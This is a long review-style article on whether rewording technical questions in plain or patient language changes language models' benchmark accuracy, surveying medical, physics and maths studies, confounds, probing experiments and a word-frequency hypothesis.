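# Does plain language change how well language models answer technical questions? Evidence and consequences for capability benchmarks

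## What rewording a technical question changes

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions. Researchers test how well these models handle technical subjects, such as medicine, physics or law, by giving them exams written in the vocabulary of the field. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about a medical problem mostly use everyday words instead. Researchers disagree about how much this difference affects a model's answers, and about whether plain words make them worse or better.

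A clinician might write that a child with a suspected genetic condition has macrocephaly, while a parent would say that the child has a big head. *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* (2024), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health, gives this pair as an example from a study of genetic diagnosis.

Suppose a model names the right condition for 80 of 100 children when the question uses clinical terms, but for only 70 of the same 100 when it uses everyday words. This ten-point drop is a wording effect, meaning a change in accuracy when a question's wording changes but its correct answer does not. The drop could have several causes. The model may have learned about the condition mostly from textbooks and may fail to connect an everyday phrase such as "a big head" with what it learned. The phrase may also be too vague to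 point to the condition, in which case a human geneticist would do worse too. The rewriting may have changed the question's length or layout, which sometimes affects models' answers. Or the model may have answered correctly both times, but the grader failed to recognise one of the answers.

### How answers become a score

Researchers compare models by giving them a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known correct answers. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right.

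Most benchmarks are multiple choice. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) ended each prompt (the text that a model receives) with "Answer:" and counted the letter A, B, C or D that the model gave the highest probability of coming next as its answer. Random guessing scores 25% on such a test and makes wording effects look smaller. If a model can work out a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A rewording that stops it from working out another 20 of every 100 answers then lowers its score by only 15 points.

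Other scoring methods compare the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes, such as a different scoring method or a different order of options, moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. Full-text scoring matters particularly for studies of wording because the options' vocabulary directly affects the score. A rare term is less probable than a common phrase, whether or not it is the right answer.

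In the open-answer format, the model writes its own reply. Grading is simple when the reply ends in a number and harder when it is prose. Older methods count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, notes that these methods tend to fail on synonyms and abbreviations, and uses other language models to judge whether the two answers mean the same. Even on its multiple-choice tests, some models picked the right option but lost the point for formatting it badly. Synonyms are a bigger problem for a study of plain wording than for most studies, because a question in everyday words may well get an answer in everyday words. A grader that searches for the technical term would then mark a correct answer wrong, and the grading error would look like an effect of wording on the model's accuracy.

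Seven benchmarks recur in the research on wording.

- **MedQA.** Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, took its questions from medical licensing exams, 12,723 of them in English, and many describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or treatment.
- **MedMCQA.** *MedMCQA* (2022) is a larger collection, with about 194,000 questions from medical entrance exams.
- **SciQ.** Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, paid online workers to write its 13,679 science questions from textbook passages.
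- **MMLU.** This is the test that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, with 15,908 questions in 57 subjects that range from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine.
- **GPQA.** Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, on which skilled non-experts with web access reached only 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026); many studies use only the hardest 198, known as GPQA Diamond.
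- **ARC.** It has 7,787 grade-school science questions, split into an easy set and a challenge set.
- **GSM8K.** Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, released these 8,500 grade-school word problems, which are open-answer and end in a number.

These tests differ in how much specialist vocabulary there is to replace. GSM8K has almost none. Its problems are about everyday activities such as baking cookies and buying soda, so a rewording experiment on GSM8K compares common with less common ordinary words, and its results may not apply to technical terms. The medical tests contain many specialist terms but also use some plain language. One MedQA question uses "pain with urination" instead of "dysuria", then mentions costovertebral tenderness and leukocyte esterase a few lines later. In some SciQ questions the specialist term is the answer,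 so replacing it would change what is being tested. For example, one asks which phenomenon causes the winds that blow from northeast to southwest (the Coriolis effect).

### Five kinds of rewording

Studies of plain language have changed quite different things about a question. The table applies five of these changes to the child with macrocephaly.

| Change | Example | What may change besides the vocabulary |
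| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday words replace the term | "The child has a big head." | Precision |
| Another technical name replaces the term | "The child has macrocrania." | How often the model met the name in training |
| An explanation joins the term | "The child has macrocephaly, a head much larger than normal for the child's age." | Length, and the information supplied |
| The whole question moves to another register | "My son's head is huge for his age. Could it be something genetic?" | Sentence structure, order, emphasis |
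| Users describe the matter themselves | Whatever the parent chooses to write | The facts |

*Evaluating LLMs for Targeted Concept Simplification for Domain-Specific Texts* (Asthana, Rashkin and colleagues, 2024) shows the difference between replacing a term and explaining it most clearly. It compares three ways to help adults read definitions from unfamiliar fields. One of its examples is a definition of arbitrary-precision arithmetic, a way of calculating in which only the computer's memory limits how exact a number can be. The definition contains the phrase "digits of precision", which a lay reader may not understand. *Simplifying* replaces the phrase with "as many digits as needed". *Defining* keeps the phrase and appends a dictionary definition of it. *Explaining* keeps the phrase and adds a sentence about what it means in this context, here that a system with more memory can calculate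 more precisely.

Simplifying produces a plain version, which the researchers warn may lose some of the meaning. Defining and explaining both produce an added explanation, which loses nothing because it keeps the original term, but puts new information into the text. The researchers' human judges preferred explanations to simplifications, but they were rating how well a text helps a person understand it, so their preference is not evidence about model accuracy. In a test question, unlike in an encyclopedia, an added explanation can also give the model the knowledge the question is meant to test.

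Swapping one technical name for another changes the meaning much less. "Ibuprofen" and "Advil" name the same drug, so if a model answers correctly about one and wrongly about the other, the difference reflects how it handles the names, since the pharmacology is identical. But generic and brand names still differ as text. Generic names often have a standard ending that marks the class of drug, such as "-cillin" for penicillins, and brand names usually lack it.

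A register is the style of language typical of a group or setting, such as a clinician's notes or a patient's own account. Moving a question from one register to another changes more than its terms. Where the MedQA question has "He denies gross hematuria", a patient might write "I haven't noticed any blood in my pee", which also changes the speaker and the tone. Some findings are hard to reword this way because few patients could report them, such as urine that is positive for leukocyte esterase. A researcher who rewrites the question must either leave such findings out, which makes the question harder, or write a patient who knows an implausible amount about their test results.

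When users describe the matter themselves, researchers don't control which facts they include. The NIH researchers asked patients to write about their own genetic conditions, and their descriptions ranged from a single sentence to a few paragraphs and varied in content as well as style. This is the closest of the five to real use but the worst suited to isolating the effect of vocabulary, because there is no specialist version of a patient's account with exactly the same information.

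### Confounds and prompt sensitivity

A confound is a second factor that changes along with the one under study and could explain the result just as well. If the plain version of a question is also longer and vaguer, length and vagueness are confounds, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the plainer vocabulary caused it.

The wording of a technical question can make a model look more or less competent than it is. A model can look more competent when the terms in the question hint at the answer. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drugs by joining nonsense stems to real endings, as in "dimicillin", and asked ten models about them. The ending alone was often enough for a model to treat the drug as real and describe it as a member of the matching class. A model may therefore answer a question about a real penicillin correctly just from the ending of its name.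 A model can look less competent when it has learned the relevant facts but does not recall them in response to a particular wording, or when it gives the right answer in words that the grader does not accept. Which error matters more depends on what the score is for, and so on whether the ability that the test is meant to measure (its construct) includes command of the terminology.

Before most of the work on plain language, researchers knew that models can react to changes that don't affect a question's meaning, a tendency they call prompt sensitivity. In an early and much-cited study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each task the same and varied only the format, such as capitalization, spacing, and the punctuation between a label like "Passage" and the text after it. Across 53 tasks, with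 ten formats for each, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest gap was 76 points, with LLaMA-2-13B. The sensitivity remained in larger models and when the prompt included more worked examples. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the researchers warned that a comparison of models in a single fixed format could contain "a significant confounding factor".

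Those models are now several generations old, and part of the sensitivity may have come from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested the small model Gemma-2 on the ARC challenge questions under twelve prompt templates. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when they scored it by the probabilities it gave the options. When another language model judged its written answers instead, the standard deviation in accuracy across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation, but their check by human graders supports a weaker conclusion for hard questions. On a sample of 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was consistently right or consistently wrong under all twelve templates for only 52%.

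Average accuracy can stay steady even when rewording changes accuracy on individual questions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, then a leading model, each GPQA Diamond question 100 times per condition. Starting the prompt with "Please" instead of "I order you" raised or lowered accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but these changes roughly cancelled out across the whole test. The largest changes came from the most extreme questions, so they are probably partly due to chance. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), an analysis of 132,000 prompt variations, reports that prompts with higher average performance also give more consistent results when their style changes.

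None of these studies was designed to test replacing technical terms with plain ones, but they show how much scores can vary from background noise. If a change of punctuation can move a score by several points, then a model that scores three points lower on a plain version may do so only because the question was changed. Separating this effect from that of plain language requires a neutral paraphrase, which keeps the specialist terms and rewords the rest.

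### Four views of the effect

Some researchers think models need specialist wording to do their best, perhaps because they learned technical subjects largely from textbooks and reference works. Others think common words and added explanations help. *Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model will do better with the more frequent wording of two sentences that have the same meaning. A more sceptical view is that familiar names and phrasing inflate scores, because a model can respond to the words without having learned the facts behind them. Mo and colleagues' work with invented drug names supports this view. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues that wording matters less as competence grows, so that a model that has mastered a task will give the same answer under almost any wording.

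## The view that models need specialist wording to do their best

A language model learns what a word means from the text around it. "Macrocephaly" occurs almost only in medical writing, often near the names of conditions that cause it, while "a big head" also occurs in text about hats, newborn babies and conceit. The argument for specialist wording is that a specialist term (a word or phrase with a fixed technical meaning in a field) therefore leads a model to accurate associations more reliably than an everyday phrase, which has many other associations.

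Bashir, in *Evaluating LLM Multiple Choice Question Answering Ability Across Different Levels*, an undated student paper from Brown University, suggests that specialist wording may also help because text full of jargon is more likely to be true. A doctor who writes up a diagnosis uses specialist terms, and an opponent of vaccination who writes a blog post mostly doesn't, so a question in specialist terms may draw an answer that resembles the doctor's text. If Bashir is right, an everyday term could lead to worse answers even when it is as specific as the medical one. "Heart attack" is about as specific as "myocardial infarction", so a model should have no trouble working out what it refers to, but the everyday name probably appears in much more bad advice.

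Either mechanism would make benchmarks overestimate how well models answer plain-language questions. MedQA and similar exams use mostly expert wording, so their scores would roughly reflect the quality of answers a clinician gets, and a patient who asked about the same illness would get worse answers.

Some evidence suggests that training text affects models in this way. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models that describe medical images. The specialised medical models, which learn mostly from reports that clinicians write for each other, gave good expert descriptions but much poorer lay ones. General-purpose models wrote more accessible but less precise descriptions. However, these results are about what models write, and a model could understand a lay phrase like "a big head" without ever writing it.

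One objection to this view is that general-purpose models learn medicine from forums, question-and-answer sites and public health articles as well as textbooks, and these sources often put everyday words next to specialist terms. In *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025) argue that this is how models learn to translate between the two, and mention clinicians who saw ChatGPT turn "pins and needles" into the medical term "paraesthesia". Models also seem able to use the same knowledge in different languages. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* reports steady results across ten languages and 4,917 cases. This supports the objection less than it seems to, because a translated case can stay just as technical, with a French medical term replacing an English one.

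A specialist term doesn't guarantee that a model will recall the right facts either. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether recent models could judge if definitions of software engineering terms were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions, the highest share of any model. The next best accepted 37.8%, and GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning accepted only 16.3%. The models were much better at rejecting false definitions, so part of the problem may be that they are too strict rather than that they don't know the terms. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that technical terms reliably improve recall.

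### Swapping terms in short questions

The macrocephaly example comes from *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay language, and self-reported descriptions* (Flaharty and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose 63 genetic conditions, including well-known ones such as sickle cell anemia and cystic fibrosis and many rare ones. For each condition, they put three to five typical symptoms into a standard question ("I have X, Y and Z symptoms") that asked for the most likely condition. Each question had a version in medical terms and a lay translation.

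The researchers tested 11 models (the NIH news release counts 10), all of them now old. Open models with about 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, got 21% to 49% right. Open models with more than 33 billion got 54% to 68%, and GPT-4 did best, with 89% to 90%. Only three of the 11 models had a statistically significant gap between the medical and lay versions, as did Google search, which the researchers ran for comparison.

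This result supports the view less than the study's reputation might suggest, but 63 conditions is a small test. With one question per condition, a model with no gains from common language would still have to miss at least six questions it had answered correctly with medical terms before a standard paired test showed a significant difference. That is a drop of almost ten percentage points, so the other eight models could have had real losses that the test was too small to detect. The NIH release does report that accuracy fell overall when common language replaced the medical terms.

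NIH's release and the study's lead author, Kendall Flaharty, also stress different things. In the release's subtitle, NIH says that the models "rely on concise, textbook-like language". In an interview with Barnes in *Inside AJHG*, Flaharty was most excited that models could answer accurately in both medical and lay language, and thought that Google searches depended more directly on medical terms. Both descriptions are fair because they are about different parts of the study. Flaharty was talking about the lay translations, on which most models did about as well as on the originals. NIH's subtitle fits the results on descriptions that real patients wrote.

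Given those descriptions, the best model named the right condition 21% of the time and the worst 1%. Some of this drop has nothing to do with wording. Patients at the NIH Clinical Center often have extremely rare conditions, and, as Flaharty pointed out, real patients don't always have the textbook symptoms. To check whether rarity explained the result, the researchers wrote standard questions about the same ultrarare conditions. Accuracy rose, so the models did know something about them. But the standard questions changed the facts as well as the words, since they listed typical symptoms instead of the ones the patient had or mentioned. The 21% therefore reflects patients' accounts as a whole, and vocabulary may be only a small part of the reason it is low.

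One other result favours the view. When the researchers deleted rare terms from the descriptions, five of the seven models they tried this on became less accurate. However, deleting a term such as "macrocephaly" without replacing it with plain words also removes a symptom that the model could have used.

Newer models answer expert-worded genetics questions better than older ones did. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, found that ChatGPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast all scored above 90% on standardized questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. However, the questions covered one fairly common disease rather than 63 mostly rare ones, and the scores don't show whether the same models would do as well on questions in lay terms.

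Bashir's own experiment used far more questions but controlled less. Five models each rewrote up to 10,000 questions from MedMCQA and from SciQ at five levels of jargon, which Bashir called professional, college, high school, elementary school and toddler, and then answered their own rewrites. Accuracy tended to fall slightly as the jargon decreased. The paper shows the trend only in graphs, and Bashir calls it tentative, for good reasons:

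- The rewriting introduced errors. One question about a test for spermine became a question about spermidine, which is a different compound.
- Accuracy went up from the professional level to the college level, which is the wrong direction for the theory.
- The biggest fall was between the elementary and toddler levels, where it is doubtful that many questions from a medical entrance exam survive at all.

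Another problem is that the models rewrote the questions but not the answer options, so a toddler-level question still came with options in the original vocabulary. The options could have supplied the terms that the rewriting removed, which would hide part of any effect. They could also have clashed with the question and caused errors. Bashir also discarded any reply longer than one letter, so if models gave long replies more often at some levels than at others, the levels would no longer be compared on the same questions. With so many questions, the slight trend is probably not due to chance, but the rewriting could easily have caused it.

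Outside medicine, the most direct test is in thermodynamics. Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025), in *From Canonical to Complex*, replaced technical terms with near-synonyms or colloquial words in 33 undergraduate questions and gave each version to GPT-4o ten times. It scored 52% on the originals, 53% after moderate replacement and 49% after severe replacement. Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so even severe replacement caused at most a small loss. Making the questions less clear, while leaving the physics the same, lowered the score much more, to 40%.

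The researchers think that the model recovered the meaning from context. This isn't surprising in their example, where "Which process of an ideal gas" became "What kind of gas step" but the question kept the symbols for changes in internal energy and enthalpy, which work as specialist terms. A medical history has no such notation to help the model. Still, if everyday words themselves misled a physics model, the effect should have appeared here, and there is only a very faint sign of it.

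### When expert style makes answers worse

*Evaluating Health Question Answering Under Readability-Controlled Style Perturbations* (Rahman and Lybarger, 2025) found that models gave worse answers to laypeople's health questions when the questions were rewritten in expert language. If models needed specialist wording to do their best, the rewriting should have improved the answers. The study used 350 questions that members of the public had posted on Reddit, each with an answer from a verified clinician. GPT-4o rewrote every question in eight styles: four reading levels from elementary to graduate school, plus formal, informal, layperson and expert. Ten open models answered all the versions, and GPT-4o graded their answers against the clinician's.

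Nearly every rewriting lowered the grades, and the formal and specialised styles lowered them more than the simple ones did in all ten models. For the best model from each of four families, expert style lowered the correctness score by 0.05 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while layperson style lowered it by 0.02 to 0.04.

This counts against the view but doesn't refute it. The original questions were already in lay language, so the layperson version changed them least and the expert version changed them most. The clinicians had also written their answers to the original posts. A simple explanation of the whole pattern is that any rewriting lowers the grades, and more rewriting lowers them further. Some versions also clearly lost information. One 364-word post about a mother whose foot had been severed and reattached became 96 words about a mother who "hurt her foot and leg". The grading was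 rough, too. GPT-4o's grades correlated with those of medical students at only 0.36, although the students' grades correlated with each other at only 0.47.

The experiment is evidence against the idea that technical wording by itself improves a model's answers. The models did no better when the questions used expert terms.

### A thousand cases in three voices

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) reports the largest effect among careful studies of the question. The researchers drew 1,000 patient cases from MedQA and had a language model retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice sounds like a case report. The other two are the patient's own. The socioeconomic voice includes worries about money and work, and the cultural voice describes symptoms through family duty, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate automated check looked for every original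 fact in each retelling, and the researchers regenerated any retelling that failed. Three physicians then read 300 retellings and found no fact missing or altered.

Twelve open models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, answered all 3,000 versions as multiple-choice questions. They averaged 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% in the cultural voice. All 12 did worse in the patient's voices, where pooled accuracy was 9.6 points lower (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0), which means 26% more wrong answers. Larger models were generally more accurate, but the researchers did not detect a smaller drop among them, and the largest model lost 11.7 points. With only 12 models, all small by commercial standards, the study could have missed a modest benefit of size.

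In one case, a 53-year-old shopkeeper has become rude to customers, muddles his accounts and can't find words. The correct answer is Pick's disease, a form of dementia that affects behaviour and language. Of the 11 models that could follow all the instructions in the study, eight chose it in the clinical-voice version. In each of the patient-voice versions, only two did, and eight chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. The patient denies having any, saying in the cultural-voice version, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there."

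Singh and colleagues think that the models mistook this metaphor for a symptom. That is doubtful, because in the socioeconomic version the patient says only that he isn't "seeing things", and the models gave exactly the same spread of wrong answers. Another difference between the versions fits the specialist-wording view better. The clinical retelling says that the man has "social disinhibition" and "executive dysfunction", which are typical of Pick's disease and common in descriptions of it. The patient says that he has "been acting real nasty" and that the register is a mess. A model that associates the disease mainly with its textbook signs would do much better on the clinical version.

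#### Is a missing term the whole explanation?

In 84 of the socioeconomic retellings, the generator model happened to add the original exam question word for word after the patient's story, so these versions contained all the question's specialist terms. If the penalty arose only because everyday words had replaced terms the models needed, it should have vanished in these cases. It was still 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from 3.2 to 10.6.

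So something besides missing terms seems to affect the model's answers, most likely the story surrounding the clinical facts. Its details about copays and family arguments may distract the model from what matters or suggest a different kind of patient. Earlier work showed that irrelevant text makes models reason less well.

However, the test used the clinical retelling as its comparison, not the exam question, and the retelling can be the more technical of the two. The shopkeeper's case is one of those with the original exam question attached. That question says he "behaves very rudely to the customers" and doesn't use the terms "social disinhibition" or "executive dysfunction". Models that failed on the combined version therefore still lacked terms that may have helped them with the clinical one. It is unclear how often this happened in the other 83 cases, and the researchers call the test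 suggestive, partly because the cases are not a random sample. The test rules out the idea that the exam's own terms are enough to keep a model from failing when it reads a patient's story, but it leaves open whether more technical terms would be enough.

#### Why register alone may not be to blame

Singh and colleagues don't claim that register caused the penalty. Several other things changed with it, and they could check only some of them.

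The patient's versions averaged 261 and 301 words, more than twice the clinical versions' 117, but the penalty was about the same for the longer half of them as for the shorter half. Most also added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy, but the amount added made no difference to the penalty. About half gave no age in figures, and each such omission increased the penalty by about two points. On the 106 questions that gave the age in every version and had very little added detail, the penalty was 6.5 points.

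Two differences between the clinical and patient versions remain in any subset. The clinical versions were in the third person and the patient versions in the first, and the researchers generated the clinical versions at a low temperature and the patient versions at a high one. Temperature controls how random a model's word choice is, so the patient versions may be odder for reasons unrelated to how patients talk. The study didn't include a neutral paraphrase of matching length generated at the same high temperature, which would have separated these factors. The researchers therefore describe the result as sensitivity to "these marked retellings".

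The voices also differ from ordinary plain language. In the cultural version, the shopkeeper says that the names of things hide from his tongue "like shy birds in a thicket", which is hardly plainer than "anomia", the medical term for the same problem. The physicians rated this voice the least realistic of the three. The 9.6-point difference is good evidence that small models handle ornate or digressive stories badly, but it probably greatly overstates the effect of writing "a big head" instead of "macrocephaly".

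### Stronger models

GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini models show a similar weakness in simulated consultations, where the model questions a patient before giving a diagnosis. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) kept the clinical content the same and varied how the simulated patient spoke. Broken language lowered diagnostic accuracy substantially, and accented or non-native phrasing lowered it somewhat. The patient's mood made a modest difference in some models. Broken language is harder to understand than plain language, so this result resembles the loss of clarity that hurt GPT-4o in thermodynamics more than a change of vocabulary.

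In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) rewrote Chinese diagnostic questions as consultation-style cases in the words of patients with different levels of medical knowledge. They scored each model by averaging how often the right diagnosis was its first guess, among its first three, and among its first five. GPT-5, which was then new, fell from 73.8 on the standard questions to 67.7 on the rewritten ones. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell further, from 67.9 to 57.9.

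Most of that loss may have come from something other than everyday words. The new cases also contained traps, such as a patient who is sure of the wrong diagnosis, and false medical rumours that the model had to correct. In the same study, GPT-5 scored 74.3 on cases from an older method that reframes questions without the medical traps, slightly more than on the standard questions. Rewriting alone did not lower its score, which suggests that the traps, the patient's style or both caused the loss. Separating the two would require testing the model on the patient-style cases without the traps.

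### Missing knowledge or failed access

When a model gets the plain-language version of a question wrong, it may never have learned the relevant fact, or it may have learned the fact but failed to connect it with the everyday words. The first problem requires more training on the subject, but rewording the question may be enough to fix the second.

If a model diagnoses a case correctly in clinical wording but not in a patient's words, this suggests that it has the knowledge but fails to access it, unless it guessed or had seen the exam question before. Prior exposure is a real worry with MedQA, which has been public since 2020. Benchmark questions or close copies often end up in training data, a problem known as contamination, and a model might recognise a question in its clinical form but not in a patient's words. Singh and colleagues found a penalty for patient wording of 9.7 points on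 cases from MedQA's training set and 9.0 points on cases from its test set. Since both sets are public, this excludes only a large effect of memorised questions.

In their most informative experiment, they tried to restore the models' access to their existing knowledge without adding any. Each model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical vignette in standard medical terms, with instructions to keep every fact, drop the worries and metaphors, and add nothing. It then answered using only its rewrite and the final question in its original wording. One of the 12 models could not produce usable rewrites, so the results cover 11.

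The average penalty for the patient's voices fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points. Accuracy on the patient's accounts rose by 3.9 points and accuracy on the clinical versions fell by 1.2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Clinical voice | Patient's voices | Patient's voices, after rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2 (3) | 66.8 | 52.4 | 60.1 |
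| MedGemma, a medical model (4) | 66.7 | 53.4 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 72.9 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Ministral (8) | 59.5 | 51.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (14) | 67.2 | 59.5 | 65.5 |
| Mistral-Small (24) | 75.2 | 63.5 | 67.7 |
| Average of 11 models | 64.5 | 54.7 | 58.6 |

The models did the rewriting themselves, so the improvement can't come from new medical knowledge. They could translate the patient's words into clinical terms when told to, but apparently did not do so, or did it badly, when asked directly for a diagnosis. Telling them to ignore the patient's way of speaking helped much less, removing 14% of the penalty, or 22% when combined with an instruction to reason step by step.

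The specialist-wording view predicts this result, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of specialist terms. The rewrite also removed the story, shortened the text and put it in the third person. Part of the gain came from changes to the final question, which patients' versions often paraphrased. Rewriting reduced the penalty by 3.3 points where both of the patient's versions already contained the original question, and by 5.6 points elsewhere. Testing a rewrite that removed the story but kept the patient's own words for each symptom would show how much the terminology contributes.

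The models also invented details when rewriting, which would matter in a clinic. Of the rewritten patient accounts, 34% gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically about eight years off. Between 19% and 29%, depending on the voice, contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the patient's account. About one in eight of these invented values matched the original exam question, so the models were sometimes recalling the textbook case, a sign of contamination. The gain from rewriting did not come from these inventions, because each medically relevant addition made a correct answer slightly less likely. Of the answers to patients' accounts that were correct before rewriting, about a fifth became wrong.

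Lost facts seem to explain most of the remaining half of the penalty. In a sample of the rewrites, those based on clinical versions kept 96% of the facts, while those based on the patient's versions kept 81% to 84%. After adjusting for how many facts each rewrite kept, the researchers detected no remaining penalty. The models still read the patient's accounts less well, but the problem arose when they rewrote the accounts, before they answered the questions.

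#### Looking inside the models

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, looked for the knowledge in the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from these numbers whether a proposed answer to a medical question was correct. If a probe that works on a textbook question still works when the question is in a patient's words, then the internal states still contain the information that separates right from wrong answers.

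The researchers took 500 MedQA questions, each with its right answer and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's language, the shorthand of clinical notes, and colloquial internet style. They trained the probes only on the textbook versions and tested them on other questions in all four registers. They measured the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect probe. This probability averaged 0.775 for textbook prose across four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and was about 0.10 lower for the other registers.

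Most of the signal therefore survived. The order of the registers is stronger evidence against the view than the size of the drop. Clinical notes, expert writing full of specialist abbreviations, were the hardest register for the probe in all four models. The patient's language was the easiest of the three new registers in three of the four. The drops were larger for more unusual text, as measured by how badly another language model predicted it. On this evidence, text unlike ordinary prose disrupts the signal, so a patient who writes in full sentences may be better off than a doctor who writes in shorthand.

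Part of the drop comes from the probe rather than the model. Probes trained on a mixture of all four registers recovered about 0.06 of it on average, so much of the information was still there in a form that the textbook probe had not been trained to detect. Other details fit the idea that distinctive terms help. The probes did best in nephrology (kidney medicine), which has many terms of its own, and worst in rheumatology, whose symptoms, such as fatigue and joint pain, also occur in many other diseases. But specialties differ in difficulty for many reasons, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing the terms.

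A probe's recognition of a correct answer is weaker evidence of what a model knows than the model producing that answer itself. The text included the proposed answer, so the model only had to register that it fitted the question. With a patient's account, the model has to come up with the diagnosis or choose among four. The probes also scored only 0.775 even on textbook prose, so they can't show that any particular fact was present in the model. The results do make it unlikely that a patient's wording simply erases what these models know.

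The researchers also tested the probes on 84 forum questions written by members of the public. The probes scored 0.70 and 0.68 on the two larger models, close to their results for the artificial patient language, but only 0.61 and 0.54 on the two smaller ones, the last barely better than chance. The smaller models may have lacked the knowledge, or the probes may have failed to transfer, because forum questions also differ from exam questions in topic and format. For the two larger models, the better explanation of errors on patients' questions is that the models had the knowledge but failed to access it.

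## The view that common words and added explanations help models

A model should learn best the expressions that appear most often in its training data. A rare word could make it fail a question it would otherwise get right, so a benchmark full of rare words would understate what the model can do. On this view, rewriting a technical question in plain language should raise the model's score, and so should adding an explanation.

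Models seem to learn rare words less well. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested how models use words that were rare in their training text and found that they performed much worse on these than on frequent words. But a model can still answer a question that contains a word it knows poorly, so supporting the view also requires evidence about how wording affects answers.

### The Textual Frequency Law

Lu and colleagues turned the idea into a rule that they call the Textual Frequency Law: when several wordings have the same meaning, give the model the most frequent one. Developers rarely publish the text that they train models on, so the researchers estimate how frequent a sentence is from public counts of single words. For a sentence of *n* words with frequencies *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the estimate is

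*F* = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

This is the geometric mean of the word frequencies. Taking the *n*th root makes sentences of different lengths comparable.

As a made-up but plausible example, a million words of general text might contain "heart" 250 times, "attack" 160 times, and "myocardial" and "infarction" once each. *F* would then be √(250 × 160) = 200 for "heart attack" and √(1 × 1) = 1 for "myocardial infarction". The difference is much smaller in a whole question, because the other words stay the same. Lu and colleagues' maths problems averaged about 26 words, and in a question of that length, replacing the clinical name with the everyday one would multiply *F* by 200^(2/26), or about 1.5. In a 117-word case, the average length of the clinical retellings that Singh and colleagues used, it would raise *F* by only 9%. So even if the law is right, it gives little reason to expect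 a large effect from replacing one term in a long case.

Lu and colleagues also offer a proof of part of the claim. It shows that if one sentence's *F* is sufficiently higher than another's, a model will predict the more frequent sentence better, meaning that it gives the words a higher average probability. How much higher *F* must be depends on two sources of error, which are how badly the model has learned the overall frequency of each word and how much the context changes a word's probability. The second could be large for technical terms, since "infarction" is rare overall but very likely after "myocardial". The researchers say that the step from better prediction to better answers is a hypothesis, which they support with experiments.

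### Eight points on school mathematics

For the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 20 paraphrases of each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, ten in simpler, more common words and ten in more complex, less common ones. For each question, they kept the paraphrases with the highest and lowest *F*. Three annotators with degrees related to English linguistics compared these two with the original, and the researchers kept the question only if all three were sure the meaning was the same. This left 738 pairs, or 56% of the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

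| Model | Rare wording | Common wording | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7 | 68.7 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5 | 88.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.5 | 67.1 | 7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.0 | 68.6 | 7.6 |

Five other sizes of Qwen2.5 gained between 4 and 9 points. On a test of commonsense reasoning, the gain was only about two points.

These results don't show that simplifying a question helps, because Lu and colleagues give maths scores for the rare and common wordings but not for the original. Models may do better on the common wording than on the original, or they may only do worse on the rare wording. The existing benchmark would understate what models can do only in the first case.

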